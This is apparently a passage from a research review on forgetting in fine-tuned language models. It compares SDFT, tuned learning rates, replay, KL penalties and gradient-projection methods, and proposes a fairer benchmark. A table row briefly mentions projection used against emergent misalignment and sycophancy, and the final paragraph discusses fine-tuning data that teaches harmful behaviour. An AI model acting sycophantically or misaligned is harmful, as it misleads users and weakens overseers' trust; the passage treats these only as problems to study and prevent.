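SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning performed similarly on the first two tasks, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam and worked over a wider range of learning rates. Models trained with either method could still forget badly if the researchers chose settings only by performance on the new task. For ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry, choosing settings this way raised the new-task score by 2.2 points but lowered earlier abilities by another 7.1 points. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings matched the new-task accuracy of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with essentially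 no forgetting. On-policy training therefore helps in some cases but isn't necessary for retention.

Tuning requires a separate training run for each combination of settings. The full search for ordinary fine-tuning used 21 combinations per task. A search that tried lower learning rates whenever earlier abilities fell by more than 2 points needed only four. It found the best settings for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third. Three of the nine ability tests were enough to choose the same settings as all nine.

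### What has been compared with projection?

Few of these remedies have had a fair comparison with projection. The table covers experiments on forgetting in language models.

| Remedy | Comparison with gradient projection | Tuning and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller learning rate | None by Lin and colleagues or Joshi and colleagues | – |
| SDFT | None by Joshi and colleagues | – |
| Less weight on confident conflicts | None by Diao and colleagues | – |
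| Freezing conflicting parameters | OGD and A-GEM | Same number of passes; unclear whether each method had its best learning rate |
| Replay | OGPSA, and A-GEM for preserving safety | One data mixture in the OGPSA study, which took longer to train than OGPSA |
| Reinforcement learning without projection | NSPO, in two studies with different results | Different rewards and training data in the two studies |
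| KL penalty | NSPO, and projection against emergent misalignment and sycophancy | One penalty strength in the first study, several in the second |

Kurin et al. and Xin et al. tuned gradient surgery and weighted sums equally carefully, but their networks learned all the tasks at the same time. A fair test for forgetting would vary the learning rate and batch size for both projection and ordinary fine-tuning, then choose each method's settings by how well the model learns the new task and retains what it learned before. It would also need to account for compute. OGPSA took 61% longer than plain training, so ten runs with it take about as long as 16 plain runs.

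Such a test should also include data that teaches harmful behaviour, because Lin and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues used only harmless new data in their experiments. Projection may have an advantage over tuning alone on harmful data, since a lower learning rate shortens the whole update, while projection can separate the useful part from the harmful part, at least when the reference gradient represents the behaviour at risk.
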